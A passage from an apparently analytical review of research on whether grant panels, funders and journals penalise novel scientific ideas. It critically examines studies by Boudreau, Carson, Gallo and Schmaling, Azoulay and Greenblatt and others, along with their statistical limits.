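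The experiment did not directly test narrow framing, because it did not compare a group that saw the projects one at a time with a group that saw the same projects together. Nobody could lose money, so ordinary loss aversion can explain the students' caution only if they took a project's average score as their reference point and felt anything lower as a loss.

None of these experiments described the same novel idea as a likely gain to some raters and a likely loss to others. Johnson and Proudfoot's question about sandwiches varied the kind of restaurant, not the gain or loss framing. A direct test would tell half the raters that one in five projects of this kind succeeds, and the other half that four in five fail. It would also vary whether they judged one project or twenty, and include conventional projects with the same odds. If the failure wording lowered scores equally for novel and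 conventional projects, loss framing would be a general source of caution. A larger drop for the novel projects would show that it adds to the novelty penalty.

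## Experiments with expert reviewers

Most raters in the laboratory experiments were students or members of the public. Grant reviewers are usually experienced scientists who have seen many projects fail, so their discount for novelty could be better informed. Boudreau and colleagues measured this discount in a real grant competition.

### A grant competition as an experiment

Boudreau and colleagues worked with administrators at a US medical school to redesign the first round of an internal grant competition for research on an endocrine disease. Applicants worked alone and described an idea and an approach in about six pages. The school received 150 proposals. The twelve best won $2,500 each and had a better chance in a second round, which offered $1 million in seed grants.

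Boudreau and colleagues invited 180 of the school's most published researchers to review the proposals, and 142 took part. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no link to it. The reviewers averaged 101 publications each. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for impact, which gave 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The proposals carried no names, and the reviewers worked alone.

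To measure novelty, a professional librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard vocabulary of medical keywords. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same competition, reports an average share of 16% and a maximum of 47%. The 2016 article converts the shares to percentiles, from least to most novel.

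The article's main estimate holds constant the reviewer, the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and features of the proposal such as its length and number of references. On this estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, because Boudreau and colleagues had publication records only for applicants from the host university.

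The penalty comes largely from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rise as novelty increases. A curve that the working paper fits to all 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs peaks when about 12% of a proposal's keyword pairs are new. The predicted score falls below that of a proposal with no new pairs once roughly a quarter are new, and at 47% it is about 1.8 points below the peak. Reviewers seem to like some novelty but distrust a lot of it. In Carnehl and Schneider's model of research questions, the value of discoveries also rises and then falls with novelty, so the curve alone does not show that reviewers are making a mistake.

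### Self-interest, noise and risk

Reviewers might mark down a novel idea because it threatens their own line of work. To test this, Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to the reviewer's field by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their field about one point lower than those furthest from it. Since reviewers received their proposals at random, closeness must have caused the difference, perhaps because experts notice more faults.

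If rivalry explained the novelty penalty, the penalty should be heaviest among reviewers whose own research is closest to the work under review. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference between close and distant reviewers, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to +1.7 points, so a large difference in either direction is possible. They also found that seniority and sex did not change how reviewers responded to closeness, but this is weak evidence about how they respond to novelty.

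The working paper found that reviewers with more publications marked novel proposals down more heavily. According to its text, they were less severe when the proposal was close to their own field. Its coefficients seem to imply that they were more severe, which would fit with established scientists protecting their territory. For a proposal at an average distance from the reviewer's field, the coefficients cancel out, so the number of publications makes almost no difference.

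Boudreau and colleagues also reject the idea that novel proposals are simply harder to judge, because the average score fell and the scatter did not grow. This is good evidence against noise as the only cause, but weaker evidence against the possibility that reviewers allowed for noise by shrinking their estimates towards the base rate. In the earlier shrinkage example, raw impressions of the novel idea varied twice as much as those of the conventional one, but the shrunken estimates varied slightly less (an SD of 4 points against 5). Reviewers who shrank their scores and believed that novel ideas were worth less on average would produce a lower average and no extra scatter, as in the experiment.

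Boudreau and colleagues base their argument about risk on reviewers who scored proposals far from their own field. These reviewers know less and should feel less certain, so if uncertainty lowered scores, they would be the harshest, but they were the most generous. Boudreau and colleagues accept that ambiguity aversion could still apply to novelty alone. That seems plausible, because a cardiologist who reads a diabetes proposal can assume that some specialist knows whether it would work, whereas nobody knows the odds for a really new idea.

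Boudreau and colleagues favour an explanation based on bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and knowledge rely on shortcuts. Experts learn to judge ideas from established work, and their judgment can fail outside it. Boudreau and colleagues reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, without directly measuring how well the reviewers understood the novel proposals. Bounded rationality alone also doesn't explain why reviewers would underrate unfamiliar ideas, since a reviewer who misreads one could just as easily overrate it.

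### How firm the estimate is

Without control variables, the novelty coefficient shrinks from −2.67 to −0.25, with a standard error of 0.20. On average, reviewers scored novel proposals about the same as others, and the large penalty appears only in comparisons of otherwise similar proposals.

One reason is the number of keywords. In the working paper, proposals with more keywords scored higher and also had a larger share of new pairs, and controlling for the number of keywords moved the novelty coefficient from −1.53 to −2.38. This adjustment is right if a longer list only reflects a fuller description. But a proposal may have many keywords because it combines several subjects, which is part of its novelty. In that case the adjustment removes something reviewers liked about such proposals, and −1.53 is closer to the penalty that applicants with novel proposals face.

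Boudreau and colleagues reply that their controls capture nearly everything that matters. The controls explain about 43% of the variation in scores, and a model with a separate term for every proposal explains about 48%. That small gap seems to leave little room for unmeasured differences in quality. Adding more measures of the applicant's record also barely changed the coefficient, which was −3.10.

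This reply is weaker than it looks, because at about 14 reviewers per proposal, the 689 pairs come from only about 49 proposals. In the working paper, novelty and 27 measures of the applicants' publication records explained 71% of the differences among these proposals. Twenty-eight unrelated numbers would explain nearly 60% by chance, so the close fit is poor evidence that the controls measure quality. The estimate is also less precise than 689 scores would suggest, because novelty varies only between proposals.

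The size of the penalty also depends on the version of the study. The working paper's preferred estimate uses all 2,130 pairs and the raw share of new pairs. Its coefficient of −2.21 implies that the most novel proposals score about one point lower than the least novel. An increase in novelty of one standard deviation lowers the score by 0.24 points, which would move a proposal down about seven places out of 150. The article's estimate implies that the same increase lowers the score by nearly 0.8 points.

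The choice of reviewers matters much more. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the scores of the experts closest to each one, the average proposal moved about 32 places.

Even with perfect controls, the study by Boudreau and colleagues could not show whether a penalty of one point, or of 2.67, is a calibrated discount. They assigned reviewers to proposals at random but could not randomize novelty, and they accept that novelty may go with lower expected value, as Fleming had found for patents. They also did not track what the proposals produced.

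### What perceived feasibility explains

The reviewers also rated how likely each project was to be carried out successfully, again from 1 to 10. In the working paper, controlling for this rating shrinks the novelty coefficient from −2.21 to −1.70, so perceived feasibility explains about 23% of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues consider that part of the discount appropriate, given what the reviewers believed. The rest must reflect lower expected impact, a higher bar for novel work, or faults that the feasibility rating doesn't capture.

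The 23% could be too high, because reviewers who dislike a proposal may mark down both its impact and its feasibility, so that the feasibility rating partly reflects the dislike. It could also be too low, because a rough rating of feasibility would explain less than feasibility itself does. Replacing each reviewer's feasibility rating with the proposal's average gives a coefficient of −1.60, which implies a similar share of about 28%.

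A more basic problem with this excuse is that the main question, given in full in the working paper, asked reviewers to rate the impact of research that "successfully addressed the questions" in the proposal. Taken literally, the question assumes success, so a low chance of success is no reason for a low score. A discount would then be correct only if novel projects were worth less when they succeed. For drugs, the evidence suggests the opposite, since novel drugs that win approval tend to earn more.

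The reviewers probably did not read the question so literally. Their ratings of impact and feasibility had a correlation of 0.69, which suggests that many gave a general opinion of the proposal twice. In a third task, they divided 100 points among the proposals according to how much they wanted each one funded. Novel proposals got fewer points here too, but the evidence was weaker (coefficient −3.19, standard error 1.66). The average proposal received 6.7 points, and an increase in novelty of one standard deviation would lower that by about a third of a point.

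The call for proposals had encouraged "out of the box" ideas. If the reviewers noticed this, the novelty penalty persisted despite a hint that the school wanted such ideas.

### Scientists who favour disagreement

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical scientists to make funding decisions about proposals that others had already reviewed. NIH ranks applications mainly by the average of their reviewers' scores, and the study tested whether scientists would use anything besides that average. The researchers emailed scientists who had recently held NIH grants, and 563 completed one of two experiments, a response rate of 9.2%.

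In the first experiment, 313 scientists each completed four rounds, ranking four projects by funding priority in each round. They used the titles and abstracts of real NIH grants. Each project came with thirty scores from an imaginary panel, with their average and a measure of their spread. Carson and colleagues assigned the scores to the projects at random, so projects with divided reviewers were, on average, no better or worse than those with unanimous reviewers.

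The scientists mostly followed the average score, but they also favored projects on which reviewers disagreed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a project's average score raised its chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of its scores raised it by 1.8 points. The scientists would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. For example, two projects averaged 6.3 on a nine-point scale on which 9 was best, but one had a variance of 3.3 and the other 9.5. Both rank near the 50th percentile by average alone, but the first ranks at the 44th and the second at the 63rd under the scientists' preferences.

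This preference for disagreement did not depend on one reviewer being especially enthusiastic or critical. Changing a score from 5 to 9 helped a project about as much as changing it from 5 to 1 hurt it. The scientists did not particularly favour projects whose reviewers had split into two opposing groups.

Scientists who worked closest to a project's topic had the strongest preference for projects with more varied scores. The variance of the scores counted about 10% as much as their average for scientists with average topic overlap, about 16% as much for those with one standard deviation more overlap, and almost nothing for those with one standard deviation less. Expertise had this effect among scientists who said they always opened the abstracts but not among those who rarely or never did, which suggests that the effect came from understanding the projects.

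The second experiment, with 250 other scientists, tested whether a tight budget makes people more cautious. They chose four projects out of ten, had to drop one after a budget cut, and then learned that they could instead add one to their original four. The projects they dropped had lower average scores and more disagreement than the three they kept. But they did not use the extra money to add projects with more disagreement, so a looser budget did not make them bolder.

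These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, in which business students avoided projects with divided reviewers even when the rules of a contest favoured such projects, because the two groups were answering different questions. The students knew that more disagreement among reviewers meant a wider range of possible results, while the scientists knew only that reviewers disagreed and may have taken this as a sign that a project was ambitious. In that case, the scientists were choosing the projects they thought had higher expected value rather than seeking risk. A separate measure of their risk aversion did not strongly predict how much they liked disagreement, which fits this reading.

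The scientists also knew that their choices were hypothetical, so they had nothing to lose. The abstracts came from grants that NIH had already funded, so none of the projects was likely to be terrible. Those who answered the email may have cared more than most scientists about reforming peer review.

Carson and colleagues calculate that a funder who adopted the scientists' preferences would change about 5% of funded projects, or about 10% if it adopted the preferences of those closest to the topic. The simplest version of the reform would use variance only to break ties between projects with the same average score. They also say nobody yet knows how reviewers' scores relate to later scientific impact, so the newly chosen projects might not be better.

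The study is a working paper that had not gone through peer review. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released an assessment of it in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Hutchins, Dumlao and colleagues, 2025) includes a brief response from the study's authors. In *Evaluation 2 of "Choose Your Moments"*, Hutchins (2025) calls the working paper "an interesting study".

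Carson and colleagues start from the view that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores, but their experiment also did not measure the novelty of any project. Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel proposals, and Johnson and Proudfoot found none among expert grant reviewers either. If experts agree that a novel proposal deserves a 4, a rule that rewards disagreement won't help it.

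### Reviewers who see each other's scores

Neither of these experiments let reviewers influence one another, but real panels do. At NIH, two to five assigned reviewers score an application before the meeting, and they can revise their scores after discussing it with the rest of the panel.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with real submissions to two research award competitions. Reviewers scored proposals independently and then saw other reviewers' scores, to test how other people's opinions affected their own. Carson and colleagues cite the work as evidence that seeking consensus gives negative scores more influence.

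If reviewers lower their scores more readily than they raise them, discussion would do the most harm to the proposals they disagree about most. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 4, for an average of 6. After seeing each other's scores, the first moves halfway towards the second, to 6, but the second moves only a quarter of the way towards the first, to 5. The average falls to 5.5. If the original scores had been 6.5 and 5.5, the same behaviour would have lowered the average only to about 5.9, and a proposal that both reviewers rated 6 would have stayed at 6.

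Whether novel proposals suffer more from this than conventional ones depends again on whether they divide reviewers, and the evidence from the grant competition suggests they don't. If so, discussion would make panels more cautious in general but add little to the novelty penalty, unless reviewers found criticism of novel ideas especially persuasive.

The scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment, who gave about equal weight to high and low scores, read a list of scores and could not discuss them with anyone. The contrast with panels suggests that some of the panels' caution comes from reviewers influencing each other. Funders may also weigh negative reviews heavily for other reasons. Carson and colleagues cite a study of applications to a British research council in which a single negative review was associated with a drop in the chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even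 when the other reviews were highly positive.

### Weaknesses and strengths

Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), tested how experienced reviewers respond to risk. They recruited 605 people who had recently reviewed for NIH or in an NIH-style process, and gave each a $20 gift card. The reviewers imagined sitting on a panel and hearing a colleague summarize a proposal they had not read. Each summary was 300 to 400 words long, and they scored it on NIH's nine-point scale.

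Every reviewer scored a proposal summary with no weaknesses and one of three riskier versions, which had a weakness in the scientific approach, the lead investigator, or both. The text about the importance and novelty of the research was the same in all three riskier versions. The description of novelty was also the same in the flawless version, and it implied that the hypotheses were quite novel.

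Gallo and Schmaling found that risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than strengths did. Ratings of significance and innovation also tracked the overall score more closely for the flawless proposal than for the riskier ones, so novelty may earn less credit once reviewers have found something to worry about.

The design partly determined this result. Gallo and Schmaling varied the risks and kept the strengths nearly constant, so strengths could matter only through differences in how reviewers rated the same text. A fair comparison would vary both, for example by pairing an ordinary hypothesis and a brilliant one each with a safe method and a risky one. Gallo and Schmaling also intended the summaries to score 1 or 2 without weaknesses and 3 to 5 with them, and a pretest on 25 reviewers confirmed that the scores differed.

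They also use "risk" differently from how decision theorists do. A poor method lowers a project's expected value as well as making its outcome uncertain, so even reviewers who don't mind uncertainty should mark it down. The experiment shows that reviewers notice weaknesses and care about them, which is their job.

Gallo and Schmaling's examples of risk include a "new or poorly constructed design or methodology". If reviewers also group new methods with poorly constructed ones, a proposal with a new method would lose marks for its approach, however well the applicant had designed it, and might gain few for innovation. A novelty penalty could arise this way without any reviewer disliking novelty. The experiment cannot test this, because it did not vary how novel the research was.

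How lenient reviewers considered themselves to be predicted their scores, but their attitudes to risk did not. Those attitudes were measured with a personality scale for openness to experience, which covers curiosity and imagination as well as willingness to take risks, so it is a rough guide to how much risk someone would take with a funder's money.

### Are expert reviewers risk averse?

The four studies differ in what the researchers changed, which limits what each can say about risk aversion.

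| Study | What the researchers varied | What the experts did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Which reviewer scored which proposal | Gave lower scores to the most novel proposals | A belief, true or false, that such proposals are worth less |
| Carson and colleagues | Scores from an imaginary panel | Slightly favoured projects with more disagreement | A belief that disagreement signals ambition |
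| Lane and colleagues | Exposure to other reviewers' scores | Gave more influence to negative scores | A belief that critics have noticed real faults |
| Gallo and Schmaling | Weaknesses in the approach or the investigator | Scored proposals with weaknesses lower | Weaknesses really do lower expected value |

Reviewers who cared only about expected value could have produced all of these results, given suitable beliefs, so none of the results requires experts to dislike uncertainty. To show risk aversion, a study would need to offer a choice between projects with the same expected value but different spreads of outcomes, and state the odds, as the experiment with business students did. None of these studies reports such a choice for expert grant reviewers.

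The results suggest that the same experts can be strict in one role and tolerant in another. Scientists close to a topic were the harshest reviewers in the grant competition, but in Carson and colleagues' experiment such scientists were the most willing to fund a project that had divided its reviewers. A specialist reading a proposal looks for faults, but when shown thirty scores, the same specialist may recognize that some critics object to almost everything. Funders could have one group list a proposal's faults and another decide whether they matter. However, Carson and colleagues' scientists were making hypothetical choices, and might become more cautious if they had to defend a failure.

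For novel proposals, the most important finding may be the lack of disagreement among reviewers in the grant competition. Adding reviewers can reduce random errors, but if most reviewers mark a novel proposal down by a similar amount, the average of fifty scores will contain the same penalty as the average of five. Hiding applicants' names won't remove the penalty either, since the reviewers in the competition never saw the names.

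Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about the limits of their judgment and giving panels a statistic on each proposal's novelty. The statistic would be easy to produce, and panels could use it to identify the most novel fifth of proposals, where the penalty is concentrated. To decide how many points to restore, panels would also need to know how such proposals turn out.

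## Records of real decisions, and whether the penalty fits the results

Funders, companies and journals keep records of which ideas they backed, and researchers can look for bias by comparing those decisions with the results. This is called an outcome test. If a panel demands more from novel projects than from conventional ones, the novel projects that barely pass should turn out better than the conventional ones that barely pass. If the panel's discount for novelty is calibrated, the two groups should turn out about equally well.

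### How averages mislead

Suppose a panel judges projects' chances of success correctly and accepts every project, novel or conventional, with at least a 40% chance. It accepts two conventional projects, with chances of 90% and 40%, and two novel ones, with chances of 60% and 40%. The average chance of success is 65% for the conventional projects and 50% for the novel ones. Someone who looked only at these averages would conclude that the panel had been too easy on novel projects, although it held both kinds to the same standard.

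The table sets this panel beside two others.

| Bar for conventional projects | Bar for novel projects | Accepted conventional projects | Accepted novel projects | Average success, conventional and novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 90% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 65% and 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 90% and 40% | 60% and 50% | 65% and 55% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% and 40% | 90% and 40% | 45% and 65% |

The panel that requires 50% from novel projects is penalizing them, even though its novel projects do worse on average. The panel in the last row is even-handed, but its novel projects do better on average, which looks like a penalty. Averages can mislead in this way because they depend heavily on projects that would have passed any sensible bar, which economists call the inframarginality problem. Where the bar was can be inferred only from the weakest accepted projects.

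Finding those marginal projects is difficult. A researcher needs the panel's scores to know which projects only just passed, and needs many of them, because a single project's outcome doesn't reveal how likely it was to succeed. If 15% of marginal novel projects and 10% of marginal conventional ones succeeded, a study would need about 680 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a difference in the rate of big hits as large as the one found for published papers, 1.6% against 1%, it would need about 5,600 of each.

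### Which grants NIH renews

Azoulay and Greenblatt did not have NIH's scores or its rejected applications, so they studied renewals. When an NIH grant ends, the scientist can compete for another cycle of funding. They followed 103,164 grant cycles, held by 37,222 scientists, that began between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of those cycles.

They measured each grant's riskiness in four ways, using the papers that acknowledged it. The table shows how many percentage points lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the least risky tenth. The estimates compare grants that went to the same review panel and allow for the scientist's age, past citations and past funding, among other things. The estimates in the last column also allow for how many papers the scientist published during the grant and how prestigious the journals were.

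| Measure | What counts as risky | Gap in renewal | Gap after allowing for papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites while ignoring the paper's own references | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
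| Standing out | Many keyword pairs that no other grant from the same institute, panel and year mentions | 4.0 | 3.0 |

It is unclear whether an estimate of the penalty for risky work should control for a scientist's papers. Panels consider those papers when they decide on a renewal, so an estimate without the control may include the effect of a weak record. But risky work may itself lead to fewer or less prominent papers, in which case the control removes part of the penalty from the estimate. Azoulay and Greenblatt report estimates with and without the control.

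With the number of papers held constant, NIH renewed the most disruptive tenth of grants no less often than the middle 80%. The remaining gap for disruption came entirely from the least disruptive tenth, which NIH renewed more often than the rest. Extreme tails and disruption also partly measure how much a scientist publishes, because a laboratory with many papers has more chances of producing both a hit and a flop. The correlation between extreme tails and the number of papers is 0.51.

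Riskier grants were renewed less often across NIH as a whole, but the size of the penalty and the kind of risk penalized most differed between institutes. The penalty stayed fairly stable over the 35 years. Azoulay and Greenblatt also divided grants by how much the original proposal overlapped with the scientist's earlier work, and pivoting lowered the renewal rate by a similar amount in both halves. NIH had apparently funded some scientists who proposed to change direction, then renewed their grants less often when they did.

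However, grants whose papers were more novel, meaning they used more keyword pairs from the previous three years, had higher renewal rates. This advantage was about as large as the penalty on risk, and controlling for novelty barely changed that penalty.

This seems to conflict with the grant competition in which Boudreau and colleagues found lower scores for highly novel proposals, since both studies used medical keywords to measure novelty. But reviewers in the competition judged plans, while an NIH panel considering a renewal can read the papers from the first grant. The novel projects in the NIH data had also already won funding and produced at least one paper. And a keyword pair that is two years old may belong to a fashionable topic that panels are glad to support. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that even a cautious agency may favour "safe" forms of novelty, which look innovative without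 being very risky.

However, *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), a review of how funders treat unconventional work, cites Packalen and Bhattacharya's (2020) finding that NIH was more likely to fund ideas that were seven to ten years old than newer or older ones.

### Is the penalty on risk too large?

A penalty on risk could be a calibrated discount. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that it is too large.

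The penalty is steeper in novel areas, where nobody has firm expectations and a sensible funder should value the chance to learn. The table shows how many percentage points the renewal rate falls for each 10-point rise in a measure of risk, for the less novel and more novel halves of grants, before adjusting for papers.

| Measure | Less novel half | More novel half | Is the difference reliable? |
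|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | 1.2 | 1.4 | Yes, but it disappears when the most novel quarter is compared with the rest |
| Disruption | 1.5 | 1.6 | No |
| Pivoting | 1.6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Standing out | 1.6 | 2.2 | Weakly |

The argument therefore rests mainly on pivoting. Azoulay and Greenblatt write more cautiously in a revised abstract that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

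Despite the steeper slope, the more novel half of grants had an NIH renewal rate about 2.4 percentage points higher than the less novel half at the average level of pivoting. The advantage shrank as pivoting increased, and reached zero only for scientists whose keyword pairs were all new to them.

Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study by Ryan Hill and colleagues, who found that the impact of scientists' work falls steeply as they move further from their past research. A panel that knew this could reasonably mark down a pivot, and perhaps mark it down more in a young field, where outsiders have little established knowledge to lean on. Someone could check in publication records whether the loss is actually larger in young fields.

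Azoulay and Greenblatt also found a larger penalty on most measures for scientists on their first grant and for those early in their careers, and a smaller one for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. The estimates for academy members are imprecise because there are few of them. Panels may have good reason to trust an established scientist's risky results more, or they may simply defer to status. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that new scientists have to move away from their mentors' work to show independence, so a penalty on pivoting is a particular problem for them.

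Their other reason for thinking the penalty is excessive is an outcome test. They counted how often patents cited the papers from each grant that NIH had renewed. The figures below compare the riskiest tenth with the middle 80%.

| Measure | Patent citations, riskiest tenth | After allowing for papers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme tails | 46% more | About the same |
| Disruption | 115% more | 55% more |
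| Pivoting | 36% more | 66% more |
| Standing out | 16% more (not significant) | 25% more (weakly significant) |

With extreme tails, controlling for papers reverses the result, and the least risky tenth has about 64% more patent citations than the middle group. On the other measures, riskier grants did better. Azoulay and Greenblatt interpret this using the reasoning in Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). If risky grants that win renewal do better than safe ones, they argue, NIH must have held them to a higher bar.

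But this test compares averages over all renewed grants rather than only those that barely won renewal, so it has the problem described above. Suppose a panel can judge each grant's worth exactly and renews every grant worth at least 51. Safe grants are worth 50 on average, with an SD of 10, and risky grants are worth 45 on average, with an SD of 20. The panel renews 46% of the safe grants and 38% of the risky ones. The renewed safe grants are worth 59 on average and the renewed risky ones 65. Risky grants are renewed less often, but the renewed ones have better results, as in the NIH data, even though the panel is unbiased.

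The pattern in the example could come from an unbiased panel or from one that sets a higher bar for risky grants, so the example does not show that NIH is unbiased. The misleading result is most likely when outcomes vary more in one group than in the other, which is almost true by definition when one group is riskier.

The patents also seem to cite the papers from which Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk, not papers that scientists wrote after renewal. A grant with one outstanding paper will tend to score high on extreme tails and also attract patents, so part of the relationship between risk and patents comes from how risk was measured. In another analysis, Azoulay and Greenblatt related the risk taken in one cycle to the papers and patents from the next. Riskier grants again did better, except that scientists who had pivoted published fewer papers. They find this analysis less convincing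 because it predicts one cycle's citations largely from another's.

Patents are also a narrow measure of success. A panel that cares about understanding disease could correctly prefer a grant whose findings no company ever uses.

### What the NIH data leave out

A grant may go unrenewed even though NIH never turned down a renewal. Azoulay, writing in 2023 about an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that some grants lapsed because the scientist lost interest in the subject or left academic research. This matters most for pivoting, because a scientist whose work has moved to another subject may apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and would then appear to have been penalized.

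Azoulay and Greenblatt think most scientists do apply for renewal, because NIH renewed 35.9% of the grants in their sample in 2015, close to the 34.5% success rate among renewal applications that year. This supports their view of scientists as a group, but the riskiest tenth could apply less often without much effect on the total. They also argue that scientists who don't apply because risky work seems to have no chance are penalized in much the same way as those who apply and fail.

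They also had to infer risk from a grant's results and assume that the scientist would continue in the same way. A wide gap between best and worst papers may come from a bold plan, or from a sound plan and one careless experiment, and a panel should treat these differently. Azoulay notes that nobody had yet checked the four measures against outside evidence, such as experts' judgments of which projects were risky. The estimates have also changed. For standing out, he reported a gap of 6.1 points in 2023, while the 2025 paper reports 4.0.

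The study leaves out grants that produced no papers. If risky grants fail this way more often, their true renewal rate and the average value of their output are both lower than the study suggests. The omission would then make the penalty look too small and the evidence that it is excessive look too strong.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also expect the penalty to be larger among all applicants than among those they observed, because NIH may already have turned away the riskiest projects. They don't claim that risk-taking causes the lower renewal rates, but they checked how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the results. It would have to matter more than everything they had measured, or work in the opposite direction.

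### Other funders

Other funders' records come closer to showing a penalty on novelty itself, though several measure the applicant's novelty instead of the proposal's.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied Sinergia, a Swiss programme that gives large grants for collaborative and groundbreaking research. Between 2008 and 2012, 255 teams applied and 114 won. The researchers classed a scientist as novel if one of their earlier papers had cited two journals that no paper had cited together before, and at least ten later papers had repeated the combination. Novel lead applicants scored 0.7 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6 and were 31% less likely to win.

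The disadvantage appeared only where at least a third of the team were novel scientists. Ayoubi and colleagues suggest that panels like some novelty in a team but doubt that a team made up largely of novel scientists can deliver. The finding that the most highly cited papers combine unusual references with very conventional ones gives that preference some support. However, scientists counted as novel only if others had repeated their combinations, so their unusual ideas had caught on. A penalty on them is harder to defend than a penalty on everyone who tries something unusual.

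Novel scientists were also about 15% more likely than other eligible scientists to apply, so there is no sign that fear of a harsh panel kept them away. They may, however, have submitted only their strongest unusual ideas. Ayoubi and colleagues say they have not shown whether the panels were justified.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-gain research. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the study found that applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants. The penalty persisted among the most cited applicants, so a weak citation record doesn't explain it. Since novel papers collect citations slowly, a young scientist with novel papers and a good citation count will probably look even better in ten years, and a panel should if anything favour that person.

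The penalty was larger for early-career applicants than for senior ones, and it disappeared for early-career applicants at top institutions. Something similar may happen in Japan, where a study described by Ke and colleagues found that competitive grants were associated with more novel work than internal funding was, but only for high-status scientists. As with the academy members at NIH, a strong reputation could help reviewers predict whether an unusual idea will work, but relying on it could also give the benefit of the doubt to the people who need it least.

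Young scientists whom the ERC turned down later published less work that was highly novel, which Veugelers and her colleagues interpret as preparation for a safer second application. Successful applicants' work did not become much more novel. So a penalty can change which ideas people propose as well as which ones win funding, and a record of applications won't include the ideas that scientists have learned not to submit.

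Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used medical keywords to identify novel proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, over ten years. Franzoni and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score, budget and call. The average success rate was 21.4%, so this is a relative reduction of 7% to 9%.

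The result suggests that the penalty can arise when people make a decision together. The panel may still have been right, if members noticed real problems in discussion that the written scores had missed. The foundation is well placed to run an outcome test, since it knows which proposals had equal scores and which of them it funded.

Not every funder shows a penalty. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a 2019 study by Lanoë of French programmes for new research areas, in which people with a history of novel research were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. Given the programmes' purpose, that is a modest disappointment, but it is not evidence of a penalty.

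They also cite two cases in which results did follow. In Britain, interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win engineering and physical science grants, but tended to be more successful when they did. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a scheme from 1990 to 2006 that let programme officers fund risky ideas without outside review. An evaluation judged it highly successful at producing transformative research, yet the officers used only a small part of the money available. In both cases the bar for funding looks too high, but the evidence is an average over the funded projects. The winning British teams could include a few spectacular successes and many failures among those that barely won funding, and the American officers may have stopped spending because the next-best ideas were much worse.

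### Feasibility and impact

Some records show how decision-makers combine their judgments, which can hint at where a novelty penalty comes from. In *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, Krieger and Nanda (2022) studied how a global drug company divided money among research projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the study as part of the evidence that evaluators emphasise feasibility. Franzoni and Veugelers report that, when researchers separate the parts of grant reviewers' scores, the quality of a project's approach and methods counts about twice as much as its potential impact.

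The weighting matters because novel projects tend to be strong on impact and weak on feasibility. Take the earlier pair of applications, a conventional one with a value of 40 and a 0.6 probability of success, and a novel one with a value of 80 and a probability of 0.3. Both have an expected value of 24. A reviewer who gave feasibility double weight might in effect count the probability twice:

0.6² × 40 = 14.4 and 0.3² × 80 = 7.2

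The novel project now looks half as good, although the reviewer has judged its value and its probability correctly.

If real panels worked this way, their mistake would be clear even without outcome data. But approach scores are not probabilities. A reviewer may also trust their own opinion of a method more than their guess about its eventual impact, and shrinkage would then justify giving that opinion more weight. The two-to-one ratio is therefore a reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't prove one.

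### Journals

Journals seem to treat novelty better than grant panels do. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals, including those that editors rejected. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual the pairs of journals in its references were. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts even when reviewers' recommendations were similar.

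Novel manuscripts also later received more citations, so the editors' preference for them at least matches the direction of the results. It is harder to tell whether the preference is as large as it should be, again because that would require comparing marginal manuscripts.

A journal editor judges finished research, so the editor can see whether an unusual idea worked and has less reason than a grant panel to rely on a base rate for unusual ideas. Novel grants at NIH also did well at the renewal stage, when the panel could read the first results, and novel drugs lost their disadvantage once they reached the last phase of human trials. Much of the penalty may therefore apply to ideas that nobody has tried yet. The evidence from applicants to the Swiss programme and the ERC is consistent with this, since their earlier novel papers were finished but their proposed projects were not.

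### Where someone has measured the error

Most of these studies show how decision-makers treated novel work and leave readers to infer whether that treatment was wrong. To measure an error directly, researchers need both a forecast and a result for each idea, including those the forecaster would have rejected.

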